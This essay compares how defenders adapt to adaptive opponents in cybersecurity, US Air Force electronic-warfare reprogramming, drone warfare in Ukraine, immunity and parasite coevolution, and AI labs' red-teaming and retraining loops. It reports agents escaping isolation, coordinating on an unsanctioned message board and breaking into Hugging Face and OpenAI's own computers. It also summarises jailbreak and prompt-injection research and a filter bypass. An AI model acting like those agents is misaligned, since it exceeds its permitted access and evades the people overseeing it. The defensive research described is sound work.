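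The flyingpenguin post criticises Hutchins's evidence. He trusts CrowdStrike's figures for how fast intruders spread, but dismisses its figure for AI-enabled attacks, which comes from the same data. His view that criminals aren't adopting AI rests on private experience that others can't check. The post also describes a case he left out, in which an amateur in Addis Ababa used commercial AI tools to break into at least fourteen companies with requests as simple as "recon this". This case is a better argument against Hutchins than the speed figures, because it suggests that AI lets many more people carry out attacks. The old defences would still apply to those attacks, and the post agrees that they work whichever side is right about AI.

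### Acting fast and adapting fast

Hutchins's examples show that an attack can be very fast without adapting. The number of Slammer copies doubled every 8.5 seconds, so a single copy could become 65,000 in a little over two minutes, too quickly for anyone to approve a response. But every copy did the same thing, so one rule that blocked its traffic would have worked against all of them. WannaCry is still spreading, but it no longer encrypts files because Hutchins activated an off switch in its code. The switch has worked for nine years because the worm can't change.

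An opponent strains the updating loop only by changing tactics quickly. Similarly, the outcome in FlipIt depends on how often each side moves, not on how long a move takes.

There is much less evidence that attackers adapt faster than before. Mandiant's investigations show adaptation mostly by people and over longer periods. As email filters improved, email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025, while phone calls to victims, which faster patching does not stop, accounted for 11%. Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and attributes the vast majority of intrusions to human and organisational failures. According to Passwork, which sells password software, Verizon's report drew on Anthropic's data about 793 malicious users of its models and found that attackers were using AI to scale up known techniques instead of inventing new ones.

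In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude Code for intrusions against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. According to the flyingpenguin post, nobody outside Anthropic has corroborated this.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. No criminals were directing these agents, but attackers who share discoveries like this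 could change tactics faster than a team of people.

Mitiga's *Under 3 Minutes* already uses the Hugging Face case to advertise a product that responds to attacks within three minutes. A quick response limits the damage, and an owner can safely automate narrow responses, such as disconnecting a machine or cancelling a password, because people can set the limits beforehand and reverse mistakes. Letting the software rewrite its own detection rules during an attack gives up much more control. That would make sense against attackers who keep inventing tactics that the existing rules miss, and the Hugging Face agents are the closest documented example.

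## Reprogramming military countermeasures

Air forces have decades of practice in updating equipment against opponents who adapt. The US Air Force has a standing process for this, with named roles, deadlines and rules about which checks can wait. It shows how fast people can keep updating equipment when delays lead to deaths.

### Radar, jamming and the threat library

A radar sends out radio pulses and locates objects by their echoes. Missile crews on the ground use radar to track aircraft, and an aircraft can jam it by transmitting noise that drowns out the echoes or false signals that imitate them. Jamming also works on radio links, such as the one between a drone and its pilot. The contest over all these signals is called electronic warfare.

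An aircraft's equipment must identify the radar before it can respond correctly. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, compares the traditional method to a memory game. A receiver measures properties of each signal, such as its frequency, the length of its pulses and how often they repeat. Software then looks for a match in a threat library, a list of known radars that intelligence analysts have built from earlier encounters. The aircraft carries this library in a mission data file, which can also contain planned responses.

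Suppose the library lists a missile radar that transmits at 3,000 megahertz with 1,000 pulses a second. If the radar's crew switches to 3,200 megahertz and 1,400 pulses, the software may find no match, although the missiles are as dangerous as before.

Adding the new signal to the file is a refit. But the file can't describe threats outside the range that it and the software reading it were built for. Those threats require a change to the aircraft's flight program, which is a redesign. Routine changes to the flight program take up to two years to reach aircraft. Programmers told Vedula and colleagues that they sometimes put a workaround in the data file that makes the system respond properly until the new program arrives. These workarounds can make later updates harder.

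### From an unknown signal to a new file

A manual, the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), sets out the process.

1. Notice the change. A squadron in Texas runs software that flags signals unlike the known ones, and aircrews report problems after missions. The reprogramming centre, which writes the new files, asks intelligence analysts whether the signal is a genuine mode of the radar, but starts work without waiting for their answer.
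2. Set the priority. A higher command, such as Air Combat Command, confirms that a change is necessary and treats it as routine, urgent or an emergency.
3. Choose a response. Engineers work out how the new signal affects the aircraft's equipment. The options are to do nothing, change tactics, reprogram, modify the hardware or buy new hardware. The centre also recommends interim measures to crews.
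4. Write and test the file. The centre tests it in a laboratory and, if necessary, in flight. It also checks that the file works with the ground equipment used to load it and test aircraft systems. In an emergency, it releases the file before making this last check.
5. Release it. The centre sends the file over a classified network, with a message explaining the effects of installing it or not. The command authorises units to install the file, and commanders decide which software to load.

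In emergencies, the centre works around the clock and aims to release the change within 24 hours. It aims to release urgent changes within 72 hours, while routine ones wait for scheduled updates. Both goals are measured from when the command confirms that a change is needed, so they exclude the time spent noticing and understanding the signal.

### How long a cycle takes

That earlier work can take far longer. Vedula and colleagues asked the people responsible for each step to estimate how long it takes. The best case is an emergency change to the data file for a single radar or jammer.

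| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse it | An hour or less | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Assemble intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new data file | Within a week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Load it | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

These are only recollections, but they suggest that the process depends more on knowledge of the radar than on editing the file. Emergency updates are faster partly because the necessary intelligence often already exists, for example from another region.

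The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which handles reprogramming for most US Air Force aircraft, has tried to shorten the cycle. Its commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, said in September 2023 that F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers had been getting updates every three months. He wanted to deliver them within three hours of a pilot detecting a new threat. According to Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023), he admitted that nobody could yet move the necessary terabytes of data from the front that quickly.

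Koslov also described an exercise in which fighters met a simulated threat that was missing from their files and "lost" several aircraft. Specialists in Florida sent an updated file in time for the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had arrived, flew without it and lost aircraft again. Once the unit loaded the file, the losses stopped.

In June 2024, after the wing's first internal exercise, Koslov said that more than half of its 70-odd systems could be updated in about three hours or less. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* reports that he mostly credited better procedures. This is the wing commander's own claim, and an exercise probably skips much of the intelligence work that takes months in the table. A year later, his successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, claimed only that the wing had halved the time for reprogramming waveforms,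 the signal patterns its systems transmit, "in some cases", according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025).

### Countermeasures held in reserve

Opponents can also hold back a change until it will do the most damage. In February 2022, twelve F-35 fighters flew from Utah to Germany to collect signals from air defences in and around Ukraine, without entering the country. Air Force Times' *The USAF sent F-35s to defend NATO. Here's what it learned* (2023) quotes their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, on a Russian-made SA-20 missile system that the aircraft did not identify, although intelligence had already placed one there. Andrle thought the radar might have been using a war reserve mode, which its owners don't use in peacetime so that nobody can prepare for it. The aircraft flagged the object, and personnel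 updated the data and loaded it back into the jet.

The human cycle worked, but under easy conditions. Another source had already identified the missile system, and nobody was shooting at the F-35s. Andrle did not say how long the update took.

A reserve mode works best the first time, because using it shows the other side what to prepare for. British commanders faced this problem in the Second World War with Window, their code name for strips of metal foil dropped in bundles to fill a radar's screen with false echoes. The strips were cut to half the radar's wavelength. Britain had the method ready in 1942 but held it back, because the Germans could copy it from the first strips they found and use it against British radar. Germany had developed the same idea and kept it secret for the same reason.

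By mid-1943 Britain had better radar on the way and less to fear from German bombers. The Royal Air Force first used Window, strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 aircraft, about 1.5%, compared with about 6% in earlier raids on the city. German fighter crews first responded by relying more on searchlights and the light of fires to find bombers. Over the following months they received a new radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips barely affected. British scientists learned its frequency only in July 1944, when a German crew landed a night fighter in England by mistake, and bombers then began dropping longer strips. Each side could make its countermeasure quickly once it understood the other's radar, so secrecy delayed countermeasures more than manufacturing did.

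### Weeks per cycle in Ukraine

Both sides have adapted much faster in the war in Ukraine. In spring 2022, Ukrainian troops used commercial Mavic drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the French research institute Ifri, traces what followed. Russia brought in truck-mounted jammers, and by autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries. Small explosive drones that pilots steer by video arrived in early 2023. During that year jammers shrank from trucks weighing several tons to personal devices of 1 to 30 kilograms.

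Drone makers also moved to different frequencies. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, written for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that drones operated mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023, but anywhere from 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. A jammer that spreads its limited power evenly over those 900 megahertz, instead of the 47 between the two older frequencies, puts about a nineteenth as much power on each frequency. Defenders therefore needed many more jammers, and Molloy finds that coverage along the front still has gaps.

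Molloy estimates that innovation cycles in this war take weeks rather than months or years, and Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons can become outdated within weeks. Both judgements rest largely on interviews, and neither study measures how long individual updates take. In *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026) attribute this speed to short feedback loops between frontline brigades and the engineers and factories that support them. Successful changes then spread to other brigades. Tenenbaum also co-wrote the Ifri study, so the two institutes' accounts are not fully independent.

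Some weapons did not keep up with countermeasures. Russian jamming cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation, from 70% to 6% during Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Ukraine's broadband jamming also became largely ineffective when Russia fitted its satellite receivers with better antennas. Ukraine had to shift to spoofing, which sends false coordinates instead of noise.

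The supplier of a shared service can also abruptly disrupt a tactic by cutting off access. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network on 1 February 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* reports that this soon reduced Russia's ability to hit distant supply lines. The block was unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front, and since late 2025 Russian forces had been extending their drones' range with mesh networks, in which radios relay one another's signals.

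### Drones without radio

Fibre-optic drones ended the contest over frequencies by not using radio. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video. Jamming every radio frequency would have no effect, and a receiver that finds drones by their transmissions has nothing to detect. No new data file can help, because the defender's equipment has lost its input, as the bank's filter did when thieves could imitate customers' payment histories.

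The fibre-optic cable makes drones heavier, slower and harder to steer. Russian models typically fly 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports put their range at 50 or more. Radio-controlled drones have therefore stayed in use alongside fibre-optic ones. Defenders had to resort to nets, guns and interceptor drones against the fibre-optic models, and both sides moved tanks farther from the front.

Radio settings in the war became outdated within weeks, but fibre-optic drones, which required a redesign, took about two years to reach mass use. Ukraine began experimenting with them in 2022 but struggled to make them in quantity, and Russia increased its production from November 2024. Defenders could have prepared during those two years, since early versions were already flying.

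### Adaptation on board

Some opponents may change their signals during a single flight, too fast for any update from the ground. Modern radars can generate signals in software and switch between them freely. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, set up two programmes to put adaptation on the aircraft or vehicle itself. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, or ARC, aims to generate countermeasures against unknown radars in real time, according to DARPA. DARPA's *BLADE* page describes a sister programme against enemy radio communications. Its software is meant to detect a new signal, work out its properties, build a jamming signal and judge from the enemy's transmissions whether the jamming worked, all without people.

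The technology has been slow to enter service. In November 2016, DARPA extended BAE Systems' contract for ARC by $13.3 million. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems to continue ARC work* (2016) reports that this phase was meant to prepare the technology for aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters. Seven years later, Koslov called a box that reprograms itself at the front "pretty far away" and said that people would have to stay involved in the meantime. In 2025, Fenner still described airmen building and testing waveforms in a laboratory.

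Narrower kinds of on-board autonomy have reached the battlefield. Some Ukrainian drones can lock on to the image of a target that a person has approved and steer towards it after jamming cuts the link. Sweijs and colleagues call this "last mile targeting". The drone does not need to learn anything about the jammer, because its designers knew that the link might fail.

A jammer like the one DARPA wants would be an agent in the weak sense, since it would abandon a signal that stopped working and try another. It would also learn while performing its task, whereas Drexler's model assigns learning to separate services. Its mission could still limit its scope. Its goal would be to stop a particular radar from tracking a particular aircraft, it could act only by transmitting radio signals, and its task could end when the aircraft landed. Engineers could also bar it from frequencies that friendly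 forces and civilians use, since the Air Force already keeps data on those signals.

Two problems would remain within those bounds. Vedula and colleagues stress that even a new data file can change an aircraft's behaviour in important ways, so engineers must validate it before use. A jammer that invents signals in flight would transmit some that nobody has tested. The enemy would also control the evidence the jammer learns from. A radar crew could pretend to lose track of the aircraft, teaching the jammer to rely on a signal that doesn't work.

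### Where people kept pace

Vedula and colleagues estimate how quickly reprogramming must work against different opponents.

| Opponent | Preparing in peacetime | During a mission or conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A year or more | Hours or days |
| Nearly equal | Weeks to months | Minutes at most |

The average times that the study's interviewees gave are fast enough only for the slowest of these cases. If the three-hour updates work as well in combat as in the wing's exercise, they would also be fast enough against a less capable opponent in wartime, but still too slow for a radar that changes during an engagement. However, much of the case for updates within minutes is a forecast. The study is based on interviews and invented scenarios, and it describes speeds at which threats "can or soon could adapt".

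In the war in Ukraine, both sides have mostly adapted at similar speeds, because each side's changes must also pass through engineers, factories and training. As in FlipIt, the ratio between their speeds is what matters. But keeping pace with frequency changes did not stop losses to drones from rising. Drones caused under 10% of casualties in 2022 and more than 70% by 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Much of that rise reflects the number of drones. Yearly production grew from tens of thousands in 2023 to millions in 2025, and a defender who jams the same share of a much larger attack still loses more people.

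Human-run reprogramming cycles fell behind when people lacked information about the new signal, when a finished update sat unused, and when the solution required new equipment instead of new data. An adaptive jammer could help with the first two problems, but it could not have stopped a drone controlled through a cable, which has no radio control link to jam.

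## Immune systems and coevolution with parasites

The human immune system is a good test of whether adapting to opponents requires a central agent. Like an air force updating a threat library, it adds new threats to a record of old ones. An air force needs analysts, engineers and commanders to do this, but nobody runs the immune system, and no cell in it has a plan or information about the whole disease.

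### How the body develops an antibody

An antibody is a protein that sticks to a particular molecular shape, such as part of a virus's surface. White blood cells called B cells make antibodies and carry copies of them as receptors. The response to an unfamiliar virus has four steps.

1. Generate receptors at random. Each developing B cell cuts and rejoins segments of its antibody genes in a chance combination, so the body has many millions of different receptors before any virus arrives.
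2. Select the cells that fit. In 1957 the Australian immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that a virus doesn't teach cells what to make. It binds to the few cells whose receptors already happen to match, and those cells divide into large clones. Most of the others never meet a match.
3. Mutate and select again. Within about a week, some of the clones gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where their antibody genes mutate quickly. Cells that bind the virus better get more help from another type of white blood cell, the helper T cell, and divide more. The rest die.
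4. Keep a memory. Some of the selected cells survive for years. A first response takes one to two weeks to produce plenty of antibody, while a second response to the same virus takes a few days.

*Understanding repertoire sequencing data through a multiscale computational model* uses a rate of one mutation per 1,000 base pairs (the letters of DNA) per division, starting a day after the germinal centre forms. In that model, the gene for the antibody's larger chain has about 400 letters, so it gains an average of 0.4 mutations per division and changes in about a third of divisions. In *Optimality of Mutation and Selection in Germinal Centers*, Zhang and Shakhnovich (2010) report that binding typically improves about 100-fold in a germinal centre. They calculate that the natural mutation rate is close to the best one, because cells would collect too few helpful mutations at a lower rate and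 too many harmful ones at a higher rate.

Rapid mutation can also ruin a good antibody. *Mathematical model of broadly reactive plasma cell production* assumes that 18% of mutations help, 30% harm and half do nothing. If a cell with an excellent receptor divided six times in a row at 0.4 mutations per division, its descendants would have an average of 0.72 harmful mutations each, and about half of them would have at least one. Mouse experiments in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* show that B cells mostly stop mutating during such bursts until after the last division, which by the same arithmetic would cut the share with a harmful mutation to about 11%.

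### A fixed rule and its limit

Antibodies keep changing, but the rule that selects them stays the same. A B cell that binds the antigen present and gets help from T cells will divide, whether the virus is an old one or has never infected a human before. The rule is local, since a cell's fate depends on its own receptor and its neighbours, and no part of the body compares all the candidates. The resulting antibodies are often good but not the best possible. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* found that which mutations build up in mice depends on how easily they arise as well as on how much they improve binding.

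The body destroys or disables most immune cells that bind strongly to its own tissues. Immunologists call this tolerance. Failures of tolerance cause autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes, in which immune cells kill the cells that make insulin.

The body sets this limit from examples, which can be misleading. In 1936 Erich Traub reported that mice infected with a virus before birth still carried it as adults, because the virus had been present while their immune systems were forming. False entries among a bank's confirmed cases would distort its filter in the same way.

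The immune system can also follow its usual rules and still hurt the patient. In hay fever it responds to harmless pollen, and after a transplant it attacks the kidney that is keeping the patient alive. Selecting better antibodies can't solve either problem, because the immune system is responding to the wrong target. Doctors have to intervene from outside with drugs that suppress the response.

### Running to stay in place

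Parasites also adapt to their hosts. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep evolving just to hold their position, because the species around them are evolving too. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is.

His evidence came from fossils, which suggested that within a group of related species, the chance of extinction did not depend on how long a species had already existed. A long history of adapting seemed to give no lasting advantage. If δ is the extinction rate, a starting number N<sub>0</sub> falls to N<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−δt</sup> after time t. At 0.35 per million years, half of the species disappear in about two million years, and half of the survivors in the next two million. Some palaeontologists reject the explanation, arguing that adaptation isn't continuous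 and that other species rarely cause extinctions. The hypothesis has better support over shorter periods, where biologists can test it by experiment.

Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, in *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), studied water fleas and a bacterium that sterilises them, using dormant forms of both preserved in the mud of a Belgian pond. Each two-centimetre layer of mud covers two to four years, and the researchers revived fleas and bacteria from layers up to about 39 years old. They then exposed the fleas from each layer to bacteria from the layer below (the past), the same layer and the layer above (the future).

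Bacteria from the same period as the water fleas infected 65% of them, while bacteria from earlier periods infected 55% and those from later periods 57%. The bacteria had adapted to the fleas of their time and lost that advantage as the fleas changed. Decaestecker and colleagues explain this with a model in which bacteria spread by infecting the most common type of flea. That type then becomes rarer, which favors bacteria that can infect the next common type. The two sides can repeat this cycle, much as spammers and retrained filters did in the 2004 simulation by Dalvi and Domingos.

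Infection rates showed no trend over the whole period, so by that measure the fleas kept pace with the bacteria. But infections by the newer bacteria produced more spores and reduced the fleas' reproduction more. The evidence for the cycle is moderate, because the cycle was clear when the researchers tested three bacterial samples per layer but not in a second experiment with one sample per layer.

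Morran, Schmidt and colleagues (2011), in *Running with the Red Queen*, tested whether hosts need a supply of new genetic variation. They used a tiny worm that can either fertilise itself or mate with males. Mating mixes genes, but it slows population growth because males bear no offspring. Some populations could only self-fertilise, some could only mate, and some could do both. They kept five populations of each kind under each of three conditions: no parasite, a fixed strain of a deadly bacterium, and a strain that evolved alongside the worms. To make the third strain evolve, they bred it only from bacteria that had killed a worm within 24 hours.

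All the worm populations that could only self-fertilise died out within 20 generations when they faced the evolving bacterium. None of them died out with the fixed strain or without bacteria, and every population that could mate survived all 30 generations. Among the worms that could either self-fertilise or mate, mating rose from 20% to over 70% in the first eight generations with either strain of the bacterium. It then fell back to its old level with the fixed strain but stayed high with the evolving one, so the benefits of variety outweighed its disadvantages only while the bacterium kept changing.

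Not every parasite favors outcrossing in its host. Slowinski, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *High parasite virulence necessary for the maintenance of host outcrossing*, found that the parasite has to be very harmful to maintain it. Masri, Schulte and colleagues (2013), in *Sex differences in host defence interfere with parasite-mediated selection for outcrossing*, paired the same worm with another bacterium and saw males become rarer, because the infection hurt males more. In wild hosts, though, *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* reports that sexually produced offspring were twice as resistant as asexual ones to parasites that had evolved alongside their parents.

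### Viruses that outrun the response

HIV changes too fast for the immune system to clear it. An untreated patient produces around ten billion virus particles a day, and roughly one in three new copies of the viral genome contains a new mutation. Every possible single-letter change therefore probably arises many times a day. A patient's antibodies typically block the virus from some months earlier much better than the current virus. HIV also infects helper T cells, so it damages the process that selects antibodies.

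Influenza changes more slowly, but enough that last year's antibodies may bind this year's virus poorly. People therefore supplement the immune system's own adaptation with regular vaccine updates, in a process run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Laboratories around the world track changes in circulating viruses, and experts meet twice a year to recommend strains for the next vaccines, which regulators and manufacturers then use, as WHO (2026) describes. The February meeting covers the northern winter and the September meeting the southern one. Manufacturers need at least six months to make the shots, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*.

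Because of that delay, the 2025–26 vaccine was not updated for subclade K, a new variant of H3N2 influenza. Researchers first reported the variant in October 2025, when the Northern Hemisphere vaccine was already in clinics, and it went on to make up 92.7% of the H3N2 viruses that US laboratories characterised. Effectiveness in the table is the reduction in risk compared with unvaccinated people. The US figures for all influenza come from *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in slides from IZ Summit Partners.

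| Group and outcome, 2025–26 | Effectiveness |
|---|---|
| Canada, subclade K, visit to a doctor | 37% |
| US children, outpatient visit | 38–41% |
| US children, hospital stay | 41% |
| US adults, outpatient visit | 22–34% |
| US adults, hospital stay | 30% |
| US adults, influenza B only | 63–66% |

The last row is from Gounder (2026), *This season's flu shot is a partial match again*, which notes that the vaccine matched influenza B better. But a mismatch explains only part of the gap. Danuta Skowronski, who studies influenza in Canada, told CIDRAP that protection against H3N2 was not much lower than in earlier years, so a faster update might have gained little against it. *Influenza activity and estimated vaccine effectiveness during the 2025-2026 influenza season* estimates that the season killed between 22,000 and 74,000 Americans.

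CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that the WHO replaced all three flu vaccine strains in February 2026 for the next northern winter, then kept the same three for the southern hemisphere in September. By October, according to Gounder, some H1N1 viruses had a mutation that made the new vaccine a partial mismatch too.

Vaccines made from mRNA, genetic instructions that the body's own cells read, could cut manufacturing to six to eight weeks. American regulators approved the first mRNA influenza vaccine in August 2026. In a trial of about 40,800 people aged 50 and over, 2.0% of those who received it caught influenza, compared with 2.8% of those given a standard shot. The trial did not measure the benefit of faster updating, and faster manufacturing will not help until the strains are also chosen later. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus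 vaccines* (2026) set the strains for both egg-grown and mRNA shots on the same day in February.

Updating an influenza vaccine takes much longer than an immune response, but it helps because vaccination comes before infection, so the body already has memory cells when the virus arrives. The WHO meetings on influenza vaccines also review influenza in animals and choose viruses for vaccines against strains that might one day spread among people. Natural selection can't prepare in this way, because it doesn't favor a mutation for benefits that would come only in the future.

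### Does selection have goals?

Biologists often write as if natural selection made choices. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of science Samir Okasha asks whether such language is justified. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent that pursues survival or reproduction, with its traits as strategies, from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. The first use is easier to justify. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, organisms qualify as agents because their parts generally serve one purpose, which is less often true of genes or groups.

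The two uses can differ because selection doesn't reliably produce what a chooser would want. Suppose that each tree in a low forest makes 100 seeds a year. A taller tree shades its neighbours and makes 120, so tall trees spread. Once all the trees are tall, each makes only 80, because growing a trunk takes energy and no tree gets extra light. A short tree would now make 40 in the shade, so the forest stays tall. An agent choosing for the forest would have kept it low, since each tree would then still make 100 seeds.

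Selection is an agent in the weak sense, since Morran's worms kept mating only where the bacteria kept evolving, but it does not plan far ahead. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, defends the concept as useful to biologists, while Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, warns of dangers that its users haven't examined. The hosts of Big Biology's *Does a porpoise have a purpose?* describe the usual alternative, which is to explain a behaviour by selection on inherited differences during an arms race, without goals.

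Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, attributes goals to cells and tissues. His laboratory produced tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places. Most of these parts still moved to roughly normal positions as the tadpoles became frogs, along paths that normal development doesn't use. In flatworms, briefly disrupting the electrical signals between cells made some fragments regrow with two heads. Those worms regrew two heads when cut again, with no change to their DNA. Levin treats a goal as a state that a system works to reach despite disturbance, and holds that agents differ in how far their goals extend in space and time.

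By that standard, it is more reasonable to attribute a goal to a tissue rebuilding a face than to a germinal centre. The tissue has a shape to return to, while the germinal centre has no target antibody and only favours cells that bind better than their neighbours. Goals in Levin's sense can also be very small, so having one is no reason to expect a tissue to plan beyond its own repair.

### What adaptation costs

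Germinal centres and evolving worms show that a system can counter its opponents without a central agent if it has plenty of variation and a quick test of what works. Both processes discard nearly everything they try. B cells in a germinal centre live for about 30 hours on average in the mathematical model cited earlier, and more than nine in ten developing T cells die before they leave the thymus, the organ where they mature.

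The body can let most of its candidate immune cells die because it loses only cells. A bank can copy the method by generating thousands of candidate filters and deleting almost all of them before release. But the germinal centre holds pieces of the actual virus, so it can test a cell's binding immediately, whereas the bank has to wait for complaints to learn how well a filter works.

Evolution adapts a species through the death or failed reproduction of whole organisms. Species persisted in the pond while the bacterium sterilised many of their members, but Morran's self-fertilising worms died out within 20 generations. About 99% of all species that have ever lived are extinct. Engineers can't rely on this kind of selection when a failure could empty a pension account or kill an aircrew, so they need tests that find a bad version before anyone depends on it.

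## Red-teaming and retraining loops around AI models

AI laboratories attack their own models to find weaknesses before opponents do. They train the models on the attacks that succeed, release an improved version and start again. Some opponents are users who want a model's help with something its developer forbids, such as making a weapon. A method that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Other opponents plant instructions in an email or web page, hoping someone else's AI assistant will read and obey them. This is called prompt injection, and it can do more damage as assistants gain the power to send messages and spend money.

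A laboratory can retrain the model itself or refit a misuse filter, a smaller model that reads conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous ones. Like the invented bank's filter, it stays fixed between releases and judges each exchange. The bank learns of missed thefts when customers complain, but a user whose dangerous request gets past a misuse filter has no reason to report it. The complaints come from users whose harmless requests were blocked. A laboratory that relied on complaints would therefore only ever loosen its filter, so it has to search for the misses itself.

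### From an attack to a new version

People supply some of the attacks used to test AI models, and AI systems supply many more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks, and in mid-2026 it opened a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send email for the user. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. Before settling on an attack, it sends a draft to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. This gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's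 reasoning. OpenAI reports that its attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports.

The laboratory then has to confirm that an attack worked. This is easy with prompt injection, because the assistant either took the forbidden action or did not. Confirming a jailbreak requires judging how harmful an answer is, and AI models now do much of this judging. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had language models write a marking scheme for each test question and grade the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if its score was at least half that of the answer from a model without safeguards.

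A handful of confirmed cases is too little to train on, so the next step is to generate variants. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model imitate each observed jailbreak about 1,000 times, with different harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average against a filter trained on only one real example of each method, and about 1.3% of the time when the filter was trained with the variants.

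Retraining a filter requires both these examples and harmless requests. Anthropic also generates training data from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the filter should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that staff can update the filter for a new threat by changing the rules.

Retraining the model is harder because it requires examples of the right response as well as the attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind made these examples. The researchers created thousands of realistic conversations in which an assistant used tools such as email, and automated attackers found injections that worked in them. For each injection, the researchers ran the model again with an added warning and kept the response only if it ignored the injection and did what the user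 had asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on the examples.

A filter that blocks everything would pass any test made only of attacks, so the laboratory must also count refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues set their filter's threshold to keep the original refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs on real traffic without letting it block anything, and counted what it would have blocked. The new version replaces the old one only after this check. OpenAI, for example, released its retrained browser agent to every Atlas user.

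### What the cycle has achieved

Peng and colleagues tested six known jailbreak methods on three language models of the time. After they trained a filter on one example of each method and variants of that example, the methods' success rate fell more than 240-fold. The success rate of altered versions that the filter had not seen fell more than 15-fold.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the laboratory would spot a harmful answer soon after the model gave it. The altered versions were ready-made, so nobody was studying the new filter to get past it. They also warn that fast repair may not be enough if a single answer could do great harm. In that respect, jailbreaks for weapons research are more like the one-off attack that would do unacceptable damage than like card fraud.

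Shi and colleagues let three automated attackers adapt to each version of Gemini in two settings. Averaged over the six combinations of attacker and setting, the best attacks succeeded 89% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and 42% against the retrained Gemini 2.5. One attacker still succeeded 95% of the time against the retrained model in a setting whose tools the training data had left out. Adding a warning to the text that the model read cut this to 6%, so the warning helped more in that setting than the retraining did. Defences tested only against fixed attacks worked poorly when attackers adapted to them, which is the main reason to include an attacker in the loop. These models are long out of date, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since described much the same method.

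Sometimes retraining the filters isn't enough and the system has to be redesigned. Anthropic's earlier design used one filter for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and testers found jailbreaks that neither could recognise alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a filter that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one. With so few failures, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four even if the designs were equally strong.

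In the final version of Anthropic's system, a first check reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its answer, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. This needed a fortieth of the computing power of the single combined filter. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. But experts outside the paid programme had beaten an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools, so the test result doesn't guarantee that the final version is secure.

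### One model's filters in summer 2026

The best-documented recent cycle involves Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity filter. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

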